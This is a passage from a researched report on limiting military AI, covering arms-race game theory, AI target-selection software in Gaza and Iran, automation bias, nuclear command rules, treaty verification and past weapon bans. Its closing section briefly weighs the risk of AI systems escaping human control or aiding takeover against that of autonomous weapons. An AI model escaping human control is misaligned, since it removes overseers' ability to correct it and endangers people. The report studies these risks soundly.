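That worry is part of a more general argument against limits, which has three steps:

1. Autonomous weapons give a decisive advantage over an enemy that lacks them.
2. Rivals would promise to give them up and then build them secretly.
3. A state that kept its promise would therefore lose, so it should not make one.

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

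To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two rival states each start with a security value of 3. Building autonomous weapons lowers a state's value by 1, to account for money and accidents. If only one state has the weapons, it gains 2 and the other loses 2. If both have them, the advantages cancel out. In each cell, the state's result comes first and its rival's second.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
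|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, so both states build and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. With these numbers the argument from rivalry is correct, but any one of three changes would make mutual restraint stable.

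Suppose the weapons bring an advantage of only 0.5 and still cost 1. A state that builds alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. If its rival builds, it gets 2.5 by holding back and only 2 by building. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. In this model, the dilemma exists only if the advantage is greater than the cost.

The size of the advantage from letting weapons choose their own targets is uncertain. The best-known evidence is that last-mile guidance greatly raised hit rates in Ukraine, but a pilot using that guidance still chooses the target, so the draft rules would allow it. The additional gain from letting the weapon choose is probably large where jamming cuts the link before a pilot can find a target, or where an army has far more drones than pilots. A two-tier treaty would also leave many autonomous weapons legal, so governments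 that joined would give up less than under a full ban.

**Reliable detection.** If the original numbers are yearly values, and each state restrains itself until it catches the other cheating and then builds too, mutual restraint is worth 30 over ten years. A state that cheats undetected for two years gets 4 in each of those years and 2 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 24. Cheating beats restraint only if it stays hidden for more than five years, so mutual restraint is stable if inspectors or spies are likely to discover a violation sooner than that. This does not hold if a short secret lead is enough to win a war, because the other side then has no time to respond.

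**Fear of proliferation.** Suppose instead that if either state builds, the weapons spread to armed groups and smaller enemies, lowering each state's payoff by 2. A state that builds alone then gets only 2, so neither wants to be first. But if its rival builds anyway, a state gets −1 by holding back and 0 by building, so it builds too. Each state therefore needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

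This fear supports restraint only if the two states can stop the weapons from spreading. If other manufacturers would supply armed groups, both states suffer the damage whatever they choose, and they face the original dilemma again. Proliferation is therefore a better reason for restraint with weapons that few countries can build than with cheap drones made from commercial parts.

The example also assumes that both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but a state that expects to stay ahead may not. If the leader's weapons remained better after both sides had built them, an arms race might be worth 3.5 to it, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. Perfect detection would not change its mind, because it would not want the agreement even if nobody cheated. According to Hiebert, the United States vows in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, which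 suggests that Washington may see the contest this way. If so, reliable inspections would not be enough to win American support for a treaty. The United States would also have to doubt that its lead will last, or worry more about who else will acquire the weapons.

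## AI in target selection and nuclear command

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the AI that armies now use in war. The systems that drew the most attention in Gaza and Iran are decision-support software, which proposes targets for a person to approve. The Geneva draft covers only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves, so it does not cover this software, even if the person only glances at a target before approving it. Under the laws of war, whoever approves a strike must still do everything feasible to verify the target, but no treaty specifies how long that check must take or what it must include.

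### How software builds a target list

Maven, the main American system, began as a Pentagon project to analyse images and video. Its developers trained algorithms on vast amounts of drone and satellite footage, and the US military introduced the algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests. The data company Palantir took over, and its Maven Smart System now combines all the information on one screen.

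Software of this kind turns data into a target list in roughly five steps:

1. It collects drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and written reports, and matches them by place and time.
2. Image-recognition programs mark objects such as vehicles, launchers and people.
3. Other programs connect these objects with older intelligence records and look for patterns, such as a lorry that visits the same building every night.
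4. The software scores the candidates and sorts them.
5. A person reads the entry for each candidate and approves or rejects it.

Armies keep their scoring formulas secret, but an invented example shows how a ranking can mislead. Suppose the software multiplies a target's military value by the probability that the identification is correct. A radar with a value of 5 and a probability of 90 percent scores 4.5. A suspected headquarters with a value of 10 and a probability of 50 percent scores 5, so it ranks above the radar although it may well be something else. An officer who sees only the ranking would not know that the identification of the headquarters is less certain.

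Recognising an object also does little to establish whether it is a lawful target. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but people still had to judge who was in it.

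### Why people approve too easily

The fifth step is weaker than it looks because of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine. Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI systems make this worse by presenting wrong answers with confidence. The job also pushes officers towards agreement, because they may have to justify rejecting a target to a commander who wants more strikes, but don't have to explain approving one.

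Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests training can help, though the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake and no further targets waiting.

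Giving reviewers more time does not always help them catch errors. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same database that the software used will miss any error in that database, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. Catching such an error requires a second source, such as a photograph taken that morning.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel's army has acknowledged that it uses AI to find targets. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures, and the army wrote in November 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that year that a new system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, up from about 50 a year in Gaza before. Neither statement shows how well people checked the targets, and even a complete match could mean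 that people always agreed with the software, whether or not it was right.

The army disputes reports about a second system, Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from checking a sample that about 10 percent of the markings were wrong, and it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

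One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

A list like this can contain many civilians even if the software rarely misjudges one. Suppose a program screens a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and flags 90 percent of the fighters but only 1 percent of everyone else. The list then has 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so about a quarter of it is civilian. Confirming that each target is male would remove women from the list but leave the civilian men on it.

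The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that a database exists and that people approve the strikes, but they disagree about whether software scored people and how carefully anyone checked the results. The officers' testimony is detailed, but only the army's logs could show how long reviewers spent on each name and how often they rejected one.

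### The American campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. With help from Maven, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that attributes only part of that pace to AI.

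Speed alone does not prove that people checked the targets carelessly, because planners can review many of them before a war starts and officers can work in parallel. Fifty reviewers on duty for a full 24 hours would have had 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while five would have had about seven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, but he gave no figure.

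The worst known mistake came on the first day, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The most common explanation for the Minab school strike is that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record of it, as Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. A Space War news report cites preliminary findings of an American military investigation, obtained by The New York Times, that also attributed the strike to a targeting mistake.

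The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the missile may have hit the building that planners had chosen, and they may have chosen it because their file was wrong. A careless failure to check the file could still break the law. The mission itself cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

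It is less clear how much AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both can be true, because decision-support software is meant to make recommendations and leave the decision to a human. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry.

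People also make targeting errors from outdated files without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the targeting databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. Software can make such errors more frequent by letting planners order far more strikes based on old files in a single day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures speeds up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that would prevent them.

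US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added AI could help if it compares old files with new images, because a school playground is often visible from above, but it also gives reviewers another machine output to trust.

Supporters of military AI expect it to spare civilians. In comments to the UN Secretary-General, governments listed better precision and fewer errors than humans among its benefits, according to Bruun and colleagues. There is little public evidence either way. Shabibi found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after the military introduced the Maven software, with no sign that the software had reduced it. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the increase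 may have had other causes.

### Voluntary rules for military AI

Governments have written some rules that apply to decision-support software, but none is binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it. They promised to test their systems, keep a way to switch them off, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train the people who approve the use of AI to resist automation bias. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

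The Netherlands started a second process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and researchers. About 60 countries endorsed the documents from the first two summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Support fell to 35 countries at the third, in Spain in February 2026, where the United States and China declined to sign the declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, and the 20-point text called for clear chains of command and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

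The text asked for so little that its content probably does not explain the drop. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. They want middle powers to continue without waiting for the United States and China, because armies are adopting AI now and need to learn from one another how to use it safely. That would help the armies that take part, but it would not restrain the two leading countries. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

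The third set of texts comes from the UN General Assembly, where the United States changed sides between 2024 and 2025.

| Resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | First Committee | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Military AI, 2025 | General Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | General Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |

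Only Russia and North Korea opposed the 2024 text (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later, the American delegation said the new version risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution itself only urged states to address the subject and arranged a three-day meeting.

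That meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill, and that Russia rejected anything binding. Most states, including China, wanted a permanent UN process. Russia proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission, which decides by consensus. Just Security suggests this proposal was perhaps mischievous, because American objections had already stopped the commission from meeting formally that year.

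Governments have also said less about this subject than about autonomous weapons. In 2025, 31 states sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. One reason may be that it is harder to say what a rule should require. Nearly every government can agree that a person must approve a strike, and Israel and the United States say they already do this. To change anything, a rule would have to specify what the person checks, for instance by requiring a recent second source for every target and a record of each approval.

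### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Governments also agree in principle that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. This was the first such statement between the two countries, but it covers only the decision, not the early-warning systems, intelligence analysis and lists of options on which a leader would base it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning generated by software, choosing from responses drawn up by other software, would still be making the decision. The statement also does not define human control, and it set up no talks or means of verification.

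Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, at a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by promising to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include early warning, although a person who relays a computer's alarm arguably counts as involved. According to *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), India's 2026 statement at the Conference on Disarmament also puts human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions. Russia joined neither the Lima statement nor the 2022 pledge.

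The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025, which Mexico proposed, goes further than the Lima statement by demanding "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. According to United Nations records, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, apparently abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained.

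Britain, France and the United States rejected the resolution even though its demand was close to their own pledge. Its broad wording could be read to cover routine communications software as well as launch decisions, and nuclear states rarely accept instructions from the Assembly on how to run their forces. A vote against the resolution therefore does not show that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

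Prospects for a firmer agreement worsened in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February. Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons, while all three countries' militaries are racing to build AI into their command systems. In July, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

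Kimball argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. He proposes a joint commitment to human control, automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, regular reports by each military, and independent audits. The audits look hardest to achieve, since a state that let outsiders examine its command system might reveal how to disable it. A shared definition of human control would expose no secrets, and it could clarify whether the commitment covers the warnings leaders receive as well as the order to launch.

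## Whether a limit could be verified and enforced

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because the same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software. "Lethal autonomy" may be just a setting, as Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. Photographs of a thousand drones in a warehouse would reveal little about how they choose targets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can look for large and unusual equipment, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

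Some weapons can change modes in flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes systems that become autonomous only if they lose contact with their operator. When 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, humans had chosen the targets, but according to Project Ploughshares, a drone that had locked on could finish the strike alone if jamming cut its link. The expert group's description depends on who picks the target in each attack, so inspectors could not tell whether a drone with both modes fits it by examining the drone on the ground.

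### An inspection at a drone base

Suppose a treaty requires a person to choose every target, and inspectors visit a base with 200 one-way attack drones. They open a few and find a camera, a radio receiver, a warhead and a chip that can run image recognition. None of this proves a violation, because the pilot needs the camera and the receiver, and the treaty allows last-mile guidance, which needs the chip.

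The inspectors therefore ask for the software. The state would have good reasons to refuse even if it were not cheating. An enemy that learned how the drone recognises a tank could disguise its tanks, and one that learned how the radio link works could jam it. As a compromise, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes in *AI Verification* that inspectors examine only critical parts, such as the software that releases the weapon, and treat the rest as a closed box that may contain AI. The drone passes if only a person, and not the closed box, can issue a firing command.

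This could work for a drone that drops a bomb when its pilot presses a button. It would be less useful at this base, because a one-way drone attacks by flying into its target, and image-recognition software steers it during last-mile guidance. The inspectors would still have to open the box to learn whether the program can choose a tank itself or only follow one that a pilot has marked.

Even if a state agreed to inspection and its drones passed, technicians could load different software the next day. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that changing software is far quicker than building another missile. Inspectors could install devices that report any change, but armies also update software for innocent reasons, and an update just before a war might look like cheating. Fixing the program permanently in the chip would avoid false alarms, but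 the army could not then adapt the drone when the enemy changed its jamming.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt cites the former American official Paul Nitze, who thought it enough to detect a militarily significant violation in time to stop the cheater from benefiting. Software makes even that difficult, since an army might convert its whole stock of drones in days. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argued that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2013, because armies can develop much of the necessary software openly as last-mile guidance, and a two-tier treaty would let them test tank-hunting drones too.

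### Limits on visible features

Governments could instead limit the hardware, whatever software it runs. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because it was easier to see a missile than to tell what it carried. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones attacking people could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones.

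Inspectors could verify compliance with such a ban, but armies would have to give up weapons they already depend on. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) counts around 40 countries with armed drones and concludes that it is too late for a ban. Limits on size, range or payload would require armies to give up less, but they would not stop small drones from hunting people, because it takes little explosive to kill a person. Such limits make more sense for large weapons that few countries have, such as uncrewed bombers.

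### Records and wreckage

Altmann and his co-author Mark Gubrud would check attacks after they happen. Their scheme has four steps:

1. During an attack, the control station stores what the operator saw and did, and who was in command. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a "hash", a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
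3. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
4. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or on suspicion, and checks them against the hashes.

The delay protects military secrets, and the hashes stop an army from rewriting its account of a strike that went wrong. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

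But a hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the software computed the hash. If an army staged the original video, the hash would still match. The scheme also misses any weapon the army never registered. A one-way drone destroys its own copy of the data, and jamming may prevent it from sending the last part home. Altmann acknowledges that such weapons need separate rules and that researchers still have to study ways of cheating. Even a complete record would not show how carefully the operator thought before pressing the button.

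The scheme assumes a treaty that requires human control of every attack. Under a two-tier treaty, the same method could record the search area, time limit and target profile that an officer set before launch. Those records would be more useful than any inspection at a base for checking compliance with rules about use, and they would help investigators find out who was at fault for an unlawful strike.

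Investigators could also examine wreckage without the attacker's help. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone cannot receive commands, and strong evidence against autonomy if it has no AI chip. But a drone that is not autonomous needs no receiver if it flies to fixed coordinates, and an autonomous weapon needs no AI chip if it matches radar signals to a stored library. Other signs of autonomy are reactions too fast for a human and more drones in coordinated flight than the available pilots could steer. Kallenborn adds that advanced military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

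### Testing standards and export controls

Governments could agree on how to test autonomous weapons before using them and publish summaries of the results. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, favours such confidence-building measures over a binding ban because similar measures have regulated militarily useful technology before. Shared testing standards could prevent accidents. But armies would be reluctant to publish failures that an enemy could exploit, and results may not hold after the next software update. Campaigners might also still want to ban a weapon that passed every test.

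Export controls work best on things that are rare and hard to make, but cheap drones are common and easy to make. Guidance modules can cost as little as $50, and a Russian drone reportedly contained an Nvidia module despite Western restrictions on such exports. Lamberth and Scharre explain that chip controls are most effective when developers are training large AI models, which takes thousands of chips. Running a trained model takes far fewer, and copies of the model can leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

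The need for agreement can also delay export controls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate exports of arms and related technology.

A more speculative idea is to build the limits into the weapons' chips. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a chip that only reported on a drone's behaviour would offer weak assurance, because an army could stop the reports and break its commitments at any moment. A chip that enforced the rules would offer stronger assurance, but the army would have to trust it not to disable the drone in battle.

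### A ban limited to weapons that target people

The narrower ban that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want would not solve the software problem, since a target profile is a file and technicians could load one for people onto a drone built to attack lorries. Its advantage is that it is simple, and Lamberth and Scharre find that armies in wartime have generally followed complete bans more consistently than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany, for example, at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but their restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940.

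That history is a reason to prefer a flat ban on machines that hunt people to limits on where and how long they can search, which an army can exceed by accident. Gubrud and Altmann thought that records, inspections and forensic work would be enough to verify a ban on fully autonomous weapons that target people or less important military objects. They expected governments to need stronger measures for weapons that could change the balance between major powers.

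### Why earlier bans held or failed

The table compares four weapons that governments have banned by treaty. The military values are rough judgements.

| Weapon and year of treaty | Military value | How violations come to light | United States, Russia and China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Eye injuries | Joined | Held without inspections |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, higher near Russia | Victims and minefields | Stayed out | Large reductions, then five withdrawals |
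| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High against scattered troops | Unexploded bomblets | Stayed out | Heavy use by non-members |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low against protected troops | Inspections, samples and casualties | Joined | Mostly held, with serious violations |

Military value explains most of these results. Lamberth and Scharre observe that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but states keep them because they are uniquely effective politically, while nearly all states have renounced gas. The chemical weapons treaty also has the strictest checks of the four. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reports that inspectors visit declared sites, test samples and compare records, and that members may request surprise inspections, although none ever has. Yet these checks did not stop Syria's government, which still found gas useful. Syria joined the treaty in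 2013, and the treaty's own investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017.

The ban on blinding lasers came before armies depended on them. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders. A test based on what a weapon is designed to do works for lasers because armies have little use for blinding. The same test would be weaker for autonomous weapons because their makers could claim another purpose.

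Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The stigma against mines changed behaviour even outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that for decades it produced no new mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002.

This restraint weakened when the threat grew. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland plans to acquire a million mines (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*). In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on where US forces may use mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that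 the treaty still binds 162 countries, but that one of them, Ukraine, has been using mines.

Members could do little about this. They expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and declared Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty invalid, but imposed no penalty. The same pressures would affect a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the countries that feel most threatened by Russia also have the strongest reasons to want such weapons.

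The cluster munitions treaty depends even more on stigma. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) argue that the treaty has hurt the reputations of those who use the weapons, but they don't measure the damage. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have used cluster munitions openly.

Politics also affects how strict the checks are. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union got 59, while the worldwide ban on biological weapons got 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure written provisions, not compliance. But the gap suggests that strict inspections are easier to agree on when two equal rivals both want them. Talks among 128 countries with very different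 arsenals don't have that advantage.

### Whether an unverifiable treaty is worthless

Sceptics argue that an unverifiable treaty restrains only honest states. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no formal inspections, and secretly developed such weapons until defectors exposed the programme. An American government commission on AI called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", in a report that Altmann quotes.

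Most of the laws of war have no inspectors. Nearly 40 percent of the 128 arms control agreements in the Uppsala database that Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied have no oversight mechanism. That figure does not show how well states kept those agreements, but Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has compliance measures.

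Such rules work largely inside armies and governments. Lawyers check new weapons against the rules before procurement, and instructors teach the rules to officers. The rules also affect alliances and arms sales. After Britain and Norway joined the ban on cluster munitions, the United States removed its stockpiles from both countries, though it had not joined the ban. In 2016 the last American manufacturer stopped making the weapons, partly because political opposition had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make it harder to sell a banned drone or to base it in an allied country.

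But the comparison has a weakness. Surgeons can find an illegal bullet or an eye injury, so a violation may become known even without inspectors, while a strike by an autonomous drone can look exactly like one by a piloted drone. Detection matters because armies often obey the laws of war only while their enemies do. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

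Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas, which had no verification, but declared that it would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. Armies in Europe hardly used gas in battle during the Second World War. A similar condition might persuade some governments to accept limits on autonomous weapons. The condition would be riskier for these weapons than for gas, because a state could mistake a fast or well-coordinated attack for proof that its enemy had cheated, and abandon the limits itself. Strike records could show that the enemy had complied, but under Altmann's scheme they might arrive months too late.

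## How scientists and AI companies rank the risk

Even a well-enforced treaty on autonomous weapons would address only one of the dangers people expect from AI. Others include systems that escape human control and systems that help someone engineer a pandemic. Whether autonomous weapons are less dangerous than these depends partly on how danger is measured.

### Four meanings of "a lower risk"

A danger may rank lower because it would kill fewer people at worst, is less likely, or is less urgent, or because the same effort against it does less good. One danger can rank below another on one of these measures and above it on a different one.

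Suppose, with invented numbers, that autonomous weapons have a 90 percent chance of killing 50,000 people, and that losing control of AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 45,000 expected deaths from the weapons and 80 million from losing control. The weapons would rank higher only if the chance of losing control were below about 1 in 180,000. Two researchers could therefore agree about the weapons and still rank them differently, if one puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent and the other thinks it is nearly impossible.

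Autonomous weapons could be the most urgent AI risk if they will kill people next year, or if armies will soon depend on them too much to accept limits. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be much worse might still work on limiting weapons if nobody knew how to make AI controllable.

The example also assumes that the dangers are separate and that the weapons could not kill many more than 50,000 people. Some scientists dispute both assumptions, arguing that swarms could kill on a much larger scale or that armed machines would make an AI takeover easier.

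### Open letters and pledges

The best-known statement by AI scientists on these weapons is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015. Several thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. They warned that autonomous weapons could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare materials. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They also worried that the weapons would turn the public against AI in general, a reason to oppose them even if they kill few people.

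In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies asked the parties to the CCW to protect people from lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2018 pledge, signatories promised that they themselves would not take part in or support "the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. Google DeepMind signed as a company, and Hassabis and its other founders signed individually.

None of these texts compares autonomous weapons with other dangers from AI, and more recent statements have mostly addressed other subjects. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without mentioning autonomous weapons. An October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. However, the organisers of the September 2025 Global Call for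 AI Red Lines listed lethal autonomous weapons among examples of what governments might prohibit, along with AI control of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself.

The change of subject suggests that many scientists now focus more on loss of control. They may still think the weapons are as dangerous as before, since Hinton and Bengio signed letters about both risks.

### Scientists who fear both

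The scientists who campaign hardest against autonomous weapons also fear losing control of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped make the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. At the end, he says that letting machines choose to kill people will be "devastating to our security and freedom". But he is at least as well known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control, and he devoted only one of his four 2021 BBC Reith Lectures to warfare.

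According to Løvold, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in November 2026 that the Geneva agreement would "drag out discussions for years". In May 2025, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He gave no comparable figure for autonomous weapons.

Anthony Aguirre, another physicist and co-founder of the institute, argued in 2020 that some weapons that target people would be weapons of mass destruction, and that limiting them would be practice for governing more powerful AI. In 2025 Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that could replace or overpower people. Aguirre sees the two causes as supporting each other, so ranking them matters less to him.

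Hinton has come closest to ranking the two dangers, but his order depends on whether they are compared by timing or severity. In a speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he listed "lethal weapons that decide by themselves who to kill or maim" among the short-term risks that need urgent and forceful attention. He then described AI more intelligent than people as a "longer term existential threat". That month he also told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In a June 2025 podcast, he gave another reason to fear the weapons, saying that large countries would invade small ones more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died.

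Bengio's emphasis is similar. He wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, with Hinton, Russell and others. The paper lists "automated warfare" among several harms, including mass manipulation and surveillance, but gives more space to the possibility that people irreversibly lose control of AI systems.

### Scientists who rank the weapons lower or defend them

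Clear statements that autonomous weapons matter less than other AI risks are hard to find. In 2020, Aguirre had a strong impression that some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, doubted that these weapons were important. But he had not seen anyone make the argument in detail or in writing.

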